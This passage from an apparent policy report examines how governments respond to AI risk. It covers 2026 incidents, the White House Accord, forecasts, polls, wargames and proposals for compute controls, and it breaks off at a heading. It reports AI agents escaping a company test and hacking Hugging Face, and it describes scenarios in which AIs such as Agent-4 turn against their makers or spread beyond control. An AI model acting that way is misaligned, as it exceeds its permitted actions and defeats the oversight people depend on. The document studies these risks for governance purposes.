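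These incidents come close to the alarming event that Hibbard imagined in 2003. AI systems had acted outside the laboratory in ways their makers did not intend, and the makers admitted it. The table lists the main official responses and how many days after 20 July each one came. Some of the responses also had other causes, and the EU had set the date of its response two years earlier.

| Date | Response | Days | Binding? |
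|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Two congressmen introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | 3 | No, only a bill |
| 2 August | The European Commission's powers over large models begin | 13 | Yes |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | 71 | No |
| 4 October | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | 76 | No |
| 15 October | The Force adopts its charter | 87 | No |
| 5 November | The Justice Department announces its own task force | 108 | It enforces existing criminal law |
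| 31 December | Companies are due to have internal teams and outside auditors | 164 | No |
| 31 January 2027 | An independent committee is due to meet | 195 | No |
| About 12 February 2027 | The Force's report is due | 207 | No |

The kill-switch bill had sponsors from both parties. *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident* (Yona, 2026) describes it as an amendment to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The only binding new power on the list is the Commission's, and it was available so soon after the attack because European legislators had passed the law in 2024, before anybody was alarmed. That power might not have helped much here, since the model was still in testing.

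In the worked example, capability doubled every 89 days, which gave a window of 267 days. If the July attack had opened a window of that length, the Force's report would arrive with 60 days left for Congress or the President to agree on a rule, issue it and enforce it. That could be enough time for an executive order, but almost certainly not for a statute.

In June, the government used legal force within days over a model that, by Anthropic's account, had done nothing weaker models couldn't do. It is not known to have done anything similar to OpenAI after a real break-in, although letters of this kind are confidential and one could exist. The law may explain some of the difference. Export controls deal with foreigners who obtain American technology, but nobody had exported anything when agents escaped from an American company's test, and officials had no obvious legal tool for a domestic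 incident.

Criminal law has a similar gap. Lieu's office pointed out that a human who did what the agents did would have committed a felony. But the main federal hacking law punishes people who intend to get in without permission, and OpenAI did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face. The June order and the Justice Department's new unit both focus on deliberate misuse. The order tells the Attorney General to prioritize cases in which people use AI to break into computers, and Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists the unit's targets as foreign states, international criminal groups and fraudsters.

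### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

According to Crowell & Moring's legal summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the companies agreed in the one-page White House Accord to monitor their models during training and use, including for dangerous skills in hacking, biology and chemistry. They also agreed to prevent the models from hacking or getting into systems they shouldn't. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor adds another check. An independent committee oversees the people who carry out the checks.

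The Accord belongs on step one of the scale. A company that breaks it faces no legal consequences, and its auditors can only complain to the company or the committee, whereas an auditor under a licensing law can stop a product. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised self-policing. The Accord does resemble step three in that outsiders inspect the work, and it also covers training, which most of the laws on release do not.

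On the same day, Trump ordered his officials to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allowed. The new term covers systems that companies already sell, so anyone drafting a law about machines smarter than people will need a different term for those machines.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced five days later, includes the Vice President and the Defense Secretary, and Sacks takes part from outside. Gold (2026) first reported, in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, that the Force had adopted its charter. According to Hindustan Times, the report to Trump must also cover the possible consequences of excessive regulation.

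At its first official meeting, the Force agreed to ask the President's science advisers for a study of AI risks. Stan reports that the study will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The last topic suggests that officials have begun to think about machines escaping control, as well as foreigners and criminals misusing them. The White House says the Force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. Emil Michael, a defence official and one of the vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks and other problems.

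The leaders of the Force also warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports or a failure to fix problems. The Force has no powers of its own, so the warning depends on the powers its members hold in their other jobs. Andrew Ferguson, another vice chair, runs the Federal Trade Commission, which has been investigating several AI companies. The commission can compel a company to hand over documents, but its purpose is to protect consumers and competition. Its investigation reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed the July attack. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress.

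In early December the companies met officials to discuss next steps, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026). They promised to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and wanted the independent committee to meet by 31 January. If they keep to these dates, the voluntary system will be running before the Force says whether any of it should be compulsory.

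Diplomacy is at about the same stage. Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping discussed AI in September and agreed that safety measures were needed. The two governments have agreed to keep talking, but so far neither has promised to limit what its developers build. The talks could eventually matter more than anything the Force does, because each country can restrain its own companies.

### Pauses that companies chose

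Companies began the slowdowns of 2026 without government orders. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September it paused work on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The heads of several companies also spoke in favour of slowing progress. The companies may have hoped to avoid government orders by acting first.

The pauses were short. By 19 November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Google had two new models, according to *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi's weekly AI newsletter. Anthropic was selling shares to the public that day, which gave it new owners with an interest in growth.

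A joint slowdown also carries a legal risk. In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to improve their competing products more slowly (Linford, 2026, *AI's pacing pact meets its first antitrust test*). The suit may well fail, since public support for a slower pace isn't proof of an agreement. But competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and it makes no obvious exception for products that might be dangerous. A government that wanted the companies to slow down together would need to order it or protect them from such suits, and the American government has so far done neither.

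### How far up the scale governments have gone

| Step | Measures |
|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary commitment | White House Accord; early access for officials under the June 2026 order |
| 2. Duty to disclose | Biden's order, until January 2025; California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act from January 2027 |
| 3. Licence or audit | China's security assessments; American chip export licences; the Fable 5 letter; the EU's AI Act in part |
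| 4. Prohibition above a threshold | None known |
| 5. State ownership | None known |

Governments have gone further than the funding bans and disclosure rules that Yudkowsky thought likeliest in 2000. But none of the measures on step three limits how capable a developer may make its next model. Chip licences come closest because they make training harder in China, but their purpose is to keep American developers ahead. This fits the earlier analysis of states' incentives, which suggested that states would get more involved but do little to slow development.

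All of this happened while AI had done little harm. As far as anyone knows, the agents that broke into Hugging Face killed nobody, and most people never noticed the attack. The record covers only alarming incidents in which few people suffered, so we can't infer from it what governments would do after an AI had killed thousands. Congress changed the law within weeks of the anthrax letters, and it might act as fast after a comparable attack by or with an AI, though perhaps with a badly written law. Politics may also change without a disaster. Engadget expected the Democratic majorities elected in November to investigate the AI companies, and Congress sometimes regulates an industry after investigating it, though Trump could veto a bill.

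The American government has very few people to carry out any such law. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, which Kessler cited as the source of the government's independent assessments, has a budget of $10 million a year. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that this is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The administration hired a director in April and dismissed them within days, and the next director resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute now runs it as well as the institute.

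The centre has also stopped publishing its findings, and two former officials told the news agency that its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Some people hope this will bring the centre more influence and money, while others fear that politicians will soften its conclusions. Kessler's bureau, which can shut down a model in an evening by sending the company a letter, has asked Congress for $301 million for enforcement. This is thirty times the budget of the centre, which the bureau would rely on to judge whether a model was dangerous.

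## What forecasts, polls and simulation exercises show

Researchers have asked people about how a government would react to an AI incident far worse than those of 2026, because the official record can't show this. Forecasters estimate the chance that a state will step in, pollsters ask the public what it wants, and players in simulation exercises act as officials in an invented crisis.

### Forecasts of a government takeover

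The forecasting website Metaculus combines its users' probability estimates. Its question *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) covers control of single projects as well as whole companies, through the end of 2028. In November 2025, its 82 forecasters put the chance at 20 per cent. An older question, *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*, is about whether that group will be part of a nationalized organization. In December 2024, 69 forecasters put the chance at 12 per cent.

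The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, got a higher figure from a workshop of forecasters and subject-matter experts. According to IAPS's *The US Government’s Role in Advanced AI Development*, they considered the first AI able to make AI research and development ten times faster. Assuming that somebody in the United States develops it by 2035, they gave an average chance of 34 per cent that a project led by the US government will build it. The forecasters' average was 28 per cent and the experts' was 40 per cent. The participants also split the total by type of project:

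| Who builds it | Chance |
|---|---|
| A consortium led by the government | 14% |
| A single private contractor | 9% |
| A government laboratory | 4% |
| A nationalized company | 4% |
| A private company under legal compulsion | 3% |

The state would clearly own the developer only if it were a government laboratory or a nationalized company, and those two cases make up 8 of the 34 points. People who expect the government to direct AI through contracts would therefore give nationalization a low probability and government leadership a much higher one. One play-money prediction market on nationalization excludes relationships like those between the government and military contractors, so it would count the Boeing-like arrangement Aschenbrenner describes as a "no".

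The forum essay *Soft Nationalization* similarly argues that an industry with more than a trillion dollars of private funding and tens of thousands of participants is too unlike wartime nuclear research for a new Manhattan Project. It expects the government to take control step by step. The order that suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 would fit that prediction, but it probably wouldn't count as taking control of a company.

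A more recent estimate comes from Octagon AI, a weak source whose analysis is machine-written. It reported in June 2026 that a bet on a government takeover before 2030 was priced at 40 per cent. If both that figure and Metaculus's 20 per cent before 2029 were right, the chance of a takeover would have to jump from about 7 per cent a year to 25 per cent in 2029, since (0.40 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.25. More likely, the two groups of forecasters disagree, or events in early 2026 changed people's minds.

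Forecasters have paid much less attention to limits on development. The Metaculus question *Will US government forbid an AI training run outside the US*, with a deadline of 2038, had two forecasters and a combined estimate of 17.5 per cent. Even that question is about restraining foreign projects for national security, so it could resolve "yes" while the United States continued to develop AI rapidly at home.

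All these forecasters have few comparable cases to learn from. The IAPS workshop gave its participants data on who had developed the computer, the atomic bomb and earlier advances in AI, but their 90 per cent confidence interval still ran, on average, from 11 to 61 per cent. A single outcome will also do little to show whose forecast was better, because a forecaster who says 20 per cent and one who says 40 per cent both expect that a takeover probably won't happen.

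### The government in *AI 2027*

Some forecasters write a story instead of giving a probability. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain leads the American AI industry. Chinese spies steal one of its models early in 2027, and the US government tightens the company's security but leaves it in private hands. In October a leaked memo reveals that OpenBrain's most capable model, Agent-4, may be working against its makers. The government and the company then form a joint committee, which must decide whether to keep racing or slow down.

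Superintelligence is only about two months away by then. The state can influence decisions in time only because officials were already working closely with the company when the memo leaked. In the "Slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

AI Futures Project has since revised its dates, at first towards later years. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a variant written in early 2026, gives OpenBrain two rivals only one month behind, because several real companies were by then close to the lead. This makes the government's task considerably harder, because a committee that paused OpenBrain for six weeks would put another company in front. Officials would need to restrain all three at once.

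A reader commented on the forum version of *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* that the story assumes a US government that acts competently. This assumption is reasonable for exploring what a competent government could achieve, but it means the story is not evidence that the government will be competent.

### What the public wants

In spring 2025 Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults to choose between two priorities for the government. Eighty per cent wanted it to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 per cent wanted development as fast as possible even with fewer rules. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop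 it. Only 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation.

The wording of the questions matters far more than random sampling error, which is about two percentage points in a survey of 2,000 people. The 64 per cent combines people who would accept superhuman AI after good enough tests with people who would never accept it, so a campaigner can describe the total as support for a ban and a company can describe much of it as support for safety testing. Gallup's question mentions data security, which many people want for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Neither question mentions the argument that China would build superintelligence first, which has most often persuaded American politicians to leave AI companies alone.

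Petitions are weaker evidence, because only people who already agree sign them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) cites a statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, that called for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe. The paper also cites a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI surpasses people at every task. Some of the researchers who gave that estimate may still oppose a ban.

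People can also favour slower development in a survey without giving up anything, such as a job at a data centre or some of their pension savings. The polls would be better evidence of what voters will accept if the questions included a specific trade-off, such as slower economic growth or a Chinese lead of two years.

So far, public support has produced few votes for strict rules. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed freeze on state AI laws. This kept states free to regulate AI but created no new rules. California and New York then passed disclosure laws, which are much weaker than a ban.

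The most likely reason is that few people choose a candidate because of AI. A politician loses few votes by ignoring a view that 64 per cent of voters hold if hardly any of them vote on it, while a company that opposes a rule may care about little else. An alarming event could change this quickly, and the polls give some idea of what the public would then demand.

### Forty-three games of *Intelligence Rising*

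Simulation exercises put people under more pressure than surveys do, because other players react to their decisions. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* between September 2020 and July 2024, which they describe in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Most games had 8 to 12 players. Two teams played the governments of the United States and China, and two played technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. All the teams tried to develop AI that would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did.

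Each turn represents two years. The teams divide their research effort among projects and choose a few policy actions, which they can keep secret. The facilitator then announces what happened, often after a dice roll.

Players acting as governments were usually late. They dealt with problems that existing AI had already caused, such as misinformation, while the companies were automating large numbers of jobs or nearing the final technology. Global stability, measured on a ten-point scale, typically fell from 7 at the start of a game to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Governments that took strong action on safety early sometimes shifted their attention elsewhere in later turns.

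Governments often tried to nationalize companies or partner with them, mostly near the end. Chinese teams found nationalization easy and worked closely with their companies throughout. American teams more often formed partnerships in which the company kept the final decision about releasing the AI. They very rarely used the Defense Production Act, which Barnett and Scher mention as a way to absorb private projects.

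Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly. When one did, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a strong research programme chose to cheat. The side that was behind sometimes attacked to stop the leader, and a few games ended with the use of nuclear weapons. Facilitators offered almost every team that was about to release the most advanced AI the option of waiting for safety reasons, but no team took it.

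This is striking because the players knew the danger. At least 39 of the 43 games included someone working in or training for AI development or governance. The five conference games took place at meetings of the effective altruism community, which worries about AI more than most people do. Real officials who have never discussed superintelligence would probably be even slower.

But the rules of the game explain some of this result. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed it so that companies race ahead unless governments act in advance. They also made American nationalization harder than Chinese nationalization by requiring extra checks, for instance to represent opposition in Congress. The original rules allowed two policy actions per turn, so a president could take only four in a four-year term. A real government is slow, but it has thousands of officials who can work on different problems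 at once.

Players also have less to lose than officials. No one is harmed if a team releases an unsafe AI near the end of a game, and the rules reward the team that wins. This may make players more reckless than a president would be, which would counteract the effect of their knowledge of AI.

Another reason for doubt is that the findings come mainly from three facilitators who helped design the game and had filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. The groups that booked it were mostly students, think tanks and AI companies. The client list doesn't name any government departments, although three groups fall under "other". The games are therefore better evidence of how a race can go wrong than of how often a government would act too late.

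### Officials in a crisis

The RAND Corporation, a research organization that often advises the US government, has run exercises with people who have more experience in government. By October 2025 it had run 52, using nine scenarios, according to Girven, who said the aim was preparedness rather than prediction. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the number in the hundreds. Each exercise lasts two hours. The players usually act as the President's senior national-security advisers, and the situation they face gets worse halfway through.

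*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario about a race to build AGI. American intelligence learns that China will spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for help. The players often recommended public investment and looser energy rules, and they discussed giving companies access to classified data. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage wanted bolder action, which would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

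The players who saw AGI as a prize acted as states' incentives suggest states would. Bypassing normal procedures would let governments respond sooner, but the faster response would serve the wrong purpose if the aim is restraint.

In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran four exercises with a different scenario, which produced different advice. A huge cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are now spreading through computer systems around the world.

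The players couldn't agree on a response before they knew the cause. An attack by China might call for military preparations near Taiwan, while a runaway AI would call for quick cooperation with China to lock down networks, and the government could hardly do both. The players found some steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and protecting military communications.

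The players also doubted that the government could switch off the affected machines on a large scale. It would need to know where the machines were and get their owners to cooperate at short notice. The players wanted a plan for this and said the United States had none. Many thought an effective response to an AI that had spread so widely might be nearly impossible.

In the scenario, the whole first week went on noticing and understanding what was happening. That week was part of the scenario's design, so it isn't a measurement of response lag. The disagreement the scenario caused is still informative, because 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and only such officials took part in the fourth exercise. The other 33 participants were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

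The contrast between the two scenarios resembles the effect of question wording in a poll. People talk about winning when the story begins with a Chinese programme, and about containment when it begins with runaway machines. Officials in a real crisis won't get a neutral description either, and their response may depend on whether the first briefing comes from an intelligence agency that watches China or from an engineer who watches the AI.

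RAND has also run an exercise on AI and dangerous viruses. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) drew on ten sessions with 119 participants to propose better biological surveillance and monitoring of how dangerous abilities spread. A few governments have taken part in such work. In spring 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a full-day exercise with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister. CIGI's report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urged governments to start preparing immediately.

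### When the government is competent by assumption

The AI Futures Project runs tabletop games based on *AI 2027*. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes one with a dozen players. Adler played the AI, which turns against its makers, and others played the US President, the chief of staff, and a single character representing everyone who works on AI safety.

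A participant in two other games reported opposite results. In the first, the organizers assumed an American government much more worried about AI, and much more capable, than they actually expect. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the worried and capable country. It couldn't persuade the United States to stop, and it couldn't even win over economic partners such as Brazil, because the Americans had more computing power and influence. The AIs won easily. At one point, missiles with conventional warheads destroyed much of the world's computing power.

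Two games are weak evidence, and the second began only about nine months before superintelligence. But the comparison suggests that it matters a great deal which government becomes alarmed. Rivals would gladly accept a pause offered by the country in the lead, while a country that is behind has little to offer in return for one. The beliefs of American leaders therefore matter more than those of any other country's leaders, at least as long as the United States stays ahead.

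### Where the answers agree and clash

The forecasts and games are fairly consistent about the form of state involvement. Participants in the IAPS workshop assigned most of the probability to consortiums and contractors, and the American teams in *Intelligence Rising* mostly ended up in partnerships. Direct competition between states, which often required nationalization or a partnership, occurred in a large minority of those games, and the 34 per cent figure is also a large minority. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because forecasters, players and game designers often come from the same small circle and have read the same arguments.

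Their answers differ partly because the questions differ. Metaculus users have to allow for the possibility that AI won't change much by the end of 2028, while players in a game know that transformative AI is coming. A person could, without contradiction, give a government takeover a 20 per cent chance before 2029 and still expect the government to step in at the end of every game.

Most poll respondents want AI to be safe before it is developed further, but players in the simulation exercises rarely slowed down, and the RAND advisers who faced a Chinese rival often wanted to speed up. Perhaps people change their minds when they face a rival and a deadline. Or perhaps voters would accept a slower pace and punish a government that raced, in which case the games leave out an important influence on governments. In *Intelligence Rising*, AI decided an American presidential election in only a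 few games, and only near the end.

Few of these exercises measure whether controls would come in time, since a date such as 2029 could fall before or after the takeoff. The IAPS question comes closest because it is tied to a stage of the technology, the arrival of the first AI to speed up research tenfold. Participants thought there was about a one in three chance that the American government would be in charge of the leading project by then. They weren't asked whether it would have the power to stop such a project.

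## The case for early state involvement and the objections to it

A government could lead the world's most advanced AI project and still be unable to stop it or anyone else's. People who want states involved early hope governments can secure the ability to stop such projects while that is still possible, but they disagree about how much governments should do now. Some want governments only to prepare, while others want immediate limits on AI development, or want the state to fund or build safe AI.

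### Keeping the option to restrain

Barnett (2026) asks in *The Closing Window* what could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. He works at MIRI, which campaigns for a halt, but his argument should also interest people who don't want one, as long as they think a government might reasonably want one later.

The argument for early state involvement depends on training a model taking far more chips than running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it may take only a few. A state can therefore prevent training by watching large data centres, but to stop people from using a finished model, it would have to watch every small cluster that could run it. The weights of the best freely available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A state couldn't even prove to its rivals that it had deleted a model, because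 training leaves many copies on many machines.

Restraint therefore has to start before anyone trains a dangerous model. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help develop a harmful successor, so the deadline may come before any AI can do great harm by itself.

He wants governments to be able to carry out the plan in a treaty that colleagues of his drafted in 2025. States would forbid training runs above a certain number of operations and move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and monitoring equipment would check that nobody used them for forbidden training. States would also restrict research that made the limit easier to evade. People could keep using existing AI systems. This would be a prohibition above a threshold, the fourth step on the scale, which no government is known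 to have taken.

Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose this option, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hardware** | Developers learn to fool the monitoring equipment | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new chip production | |
| **Thresholds** | | Developers spread training over many small sites; limits on research fail | Algorithms keep improving; a new kind of AI needs far less computing power |
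| **Dangerous models** | | | Somebody trains one; somebody releases one; one gets loose that can run and copy itself without people |
| **Politics** | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; states won't punish violations | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads to more countries, or the United States and China go to war | |

The five losses in the last column all involve knowledge or software. A government that has lost track of its chips can search for them, at great expense, but it can't make researchers forget a better algorithm. The ratings are Barnett's judgement and he attaches no probabilities to them, so a loss in the last column is not necessarily likely.

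### How better algorithms wear down a limit

These losses can also cause one another. For example, Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

Suppose a law sets its limit at a tenth of what a dangerous model needs today. A developer could train such a model legally after about two years if the requirement falls threefold a year, or after about seven months if it falls sixtyfold a year. The regulator then has to lower the limit, and each reduction makes the law apply to more companies whose work is harmless.

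A lower limit does not help with clusters that nobody monitors. Suppose again that a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today and that the law exempts clusters of up to 100 chips. The table shows how long the exemption would stay safe.

| Yearly fall in the requirement | 100 chips are enough after | One chip is enough after |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 6.3 years | 10.5 years |
| Tenfold | 3 years | 5 years |
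| Sixtyfold | 1.7 years | 2.8 years |

A patient violator could do it sooner. Training for ten times as long takes a tenth as many chips, so in the threefold case 100 chips would be enough after about four years. The state could lower the exemption to ten chips, but its inspectors would then have to visit small firms and university departments. Barnett thinks control through chips will probably be infeasible once a single consumer graphics chip is enough.

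He concludes that governments would probably have to restrict some research to hold AI back for more than a few months. Officials might regularly interview the fairly small number of people able to advance the frontier. These interviews would be far less useful once AI systems did the research themselves.

For now, Barnett recommends much milder steps, none of which would stop a training run. Governments would register AI chips and require new ones to report their location in order to work. Chip owners would rent computing power to small customers over the internet, which would keep the chips in large data centres. Companies would have to tell the government about dangerous abilities, and the United States and China might exchange information about where their data centres are. Governments would also fund research into monitoring equipment that could withstand attack by another state, which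 nobody has yet built.

The steps are feasible because a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, using memory and machinery from a handful of suppliers. Barnett would keep production concentrated by restricting exports of chip-making equipment, although this also gives China a reason to develop its own.

A sceptic could object that this argument recommends acting now in any year, however weak AI is. Barnett concedes that nobody can recognize a point of no return in advance, so there would never be a good time to wait. The best reply is that the steps impose little burden and that one of the losses from waiting can be measured. Most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, but the number of chips elsewhere is growing quickly. This is a good reason to start a register soon but a poor reason for a ban, because a ban imposes a large burden and an argument that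 applies equally well in every year can't show that this is the right year for one.

### Building capacity before making rules

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, also want governments to prepare, but they worry more about premature rules. They point to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind it. The bill's limit would have been outdated within a year, much sooner than Hibbard's. They also cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete.

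They recommend that legislatures let an agency decide which models a law covers, since an agency can change a definition much faster than a legislature can pass a bill. Meanwhile, they think the government should build up its ability to regulate. It would collect reports from companies, arrange audits, protect employees who report dangers, test models and help companies guard their weights. It would also hire more experts than it currently needs and keep a reserve of people from industry to call on in an emergency.

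Winter and Bullock think these measures would hardly slow innovation. For example, a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. The main cost would be public money, and Winter and Bullock would spend almost any amount of it. They argue that if a measure has a 5 per cent chance of improving the outcome of something as important as the Industrial Revolution, it doesn't matter much that the money is probably wasted.

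Barnett would accept most of this list. He differs mainly in also wanting governments to track chips, because they are losing some of their options while they learn. If an agency spends five years building expertise, and the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls threefold each year, such a model will need 243 times less computing power by the end. Officials would then have much less chance of controlling AI, even though they would understand it much better.

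Winter and Bullock also chose not to recommend broader emergency powers, because governments abuse them. They mention the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think officials used powers meant for wartime and foreign enemies against an American company. Their caution is reasonable, but it leaves one source of delay. Better information helps a state notice and understand a danger sooner, but does little to shorten the time it needs to obtain the authority to act. Winter and Bullock do suggest rules that take effect only when a specific event occurs, which could address this delay if a legislature passed them in advance.

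People may object that officials with the power to regulate will look for reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians can supervise them. The suspension of Claude Fable 5, two months after their essay, suggests a better reply. The American government had no law designed for a dangerous model, but it acted anyway, using a private letter under export rules that may not have applied. Officials who are denied a well-designed power may use a worse one instead.

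### The case for binding limits

Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, makes the basic case for restraint in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He argues that in some realistic futures, an unrestrained race won't give researchers enough time to solve alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. For anyone who accepts this, he writes, rejecting restraint in all circumstances amounts to a plan "to die" in those futures.

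He is less pessimistic about regulation within one country than about agreements between countries. A government could require a company to convince a neutral body that its next model was safe before going ahead, much as aircraft makers and nuclear plants must. But regulation in a single country has limited effect while other countries continue.

A race between countries is easier to stop than a prisoner's dilemma if their leaders fear extinction. In Carlsmith's example, if one country builds superintelligence first, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent, and if humanity survives, that country leads the world. If its rival builds it first, the chance is 60 per cent, and the rival leads if humanity survives. If both go slowly, the chance is 10 per cent, and they share influence.

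If extinction has a value of 0 and leading the world has a value of 1, then when the rival goes slowly, racing is worth 0.5 and going slowly is worth 0.9 times the value of a shared world. Going slowly is better if a shared world is worth more than about 0.56. If the rival races, racing is better, because losing means both a higher risk and a worse world. Countries with these values would do whatever they expected the other to do, so persuading each that the other will go slowly could be enough to prevent a race.

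Waiting also has drawbacks. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and a safe superintelligence might have saved many of them. Carlsmith also assumes a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of some other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, that would end or permanently ruin civilization. On this simple model, another year of delay is worthwhile if the reduction in AI risk outweighs the harm from waiting.

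Suppose the first year of safety research reduces the risk by 2 percentage points and each later year achieves half as much as the one before, so the reductions are 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.06 points. Someone who cares only about people alive today would accept another year's delay only if it reduced the risk by more than 0.75 points, and so would stop after two years. For someone who cares mainly about the future of civilization, the threshold is 0.1 points, which means stopping after five. The model supports a delay of years, but requiring near-certainty before anyone goes ahead could easily do more harm than it prevents.

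### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for binding limits is *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum credits it to Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. Its "Plan A" is a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes the plan as basically an arms control deal.

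Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the plan, describes how it would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, then trace existing ones through sales records and the electricity use of large data centres. The planners estimate that this would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Nearly all chips would go to licensed sites, where inspectors from both countries could see what the machines were doing. The monitoring technology doesn't exist yet, but the planners think it could be ready in a year or two.

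Development continues under a ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AIs about as able as the best human scientists, and use them to work on alignment inside guarded data centres. Around 2040, if people are very sure that the AIs are safe, the countries give the AIs control over things like nuclear weapons, while human governments continue to make ordinary policy. The controls on AI are therefore interim, as Hibbard's were, and the plan describes the post-Singularity order that would replace them.

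The planners want to finish within a decade or two because they don't expect the deal to last much longer. Alexander points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran survived barely two years, and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026. The hidden 1.5 per cent of chips is another reason to hurry. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 1.5 per cent of the leader's computing power would catch up with a frozen frontier after about six halvings, or four years.

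According to Alexander, the planners think a secret project would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. The four-year figure is for catching up with today's frontier, which would not by itself cause an explosion, and algorithms would probably improve more slowly if researchers had fewer chips for experiments. But Plan A requires companies to publish their research so that none of them gains a large lead. A secret project could use everything they published, so the time it needs may be closer to four years than the planners hope.

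Some people in the discussion of *AI 2040* wanted to stop research ideas from spreading. One proposed penalties for researchers who pass on new discoveries, and noted that Google had freely published the design that today's language models depend on. Another replied that if the American and Chinese governments were the only ones who knew about a very efficient algorithm, each could run it secretly. The planners also describe a "Plan S", which shuts development down for much longer, and one of them wrote that it might be better than Plan A. A third suggestion was to strictly limit the supply of chips and accept slow progress in algorithms, which its supporter thought could gain 15 to 30 years.

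Winter and Bullock would object that nobody yet knows enough to write the rules for any of these plans, and that rules are hard to change once written. A treaty would be even harder to change, because a regulator can lower its own limit but needs a rival's consent to lower a joint one. The treaty could schedule automatic reductions, but its drafters would have to guess how fast algorithms will improve, and estimates of that rate differ twentyfold.

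### What rivals would gain

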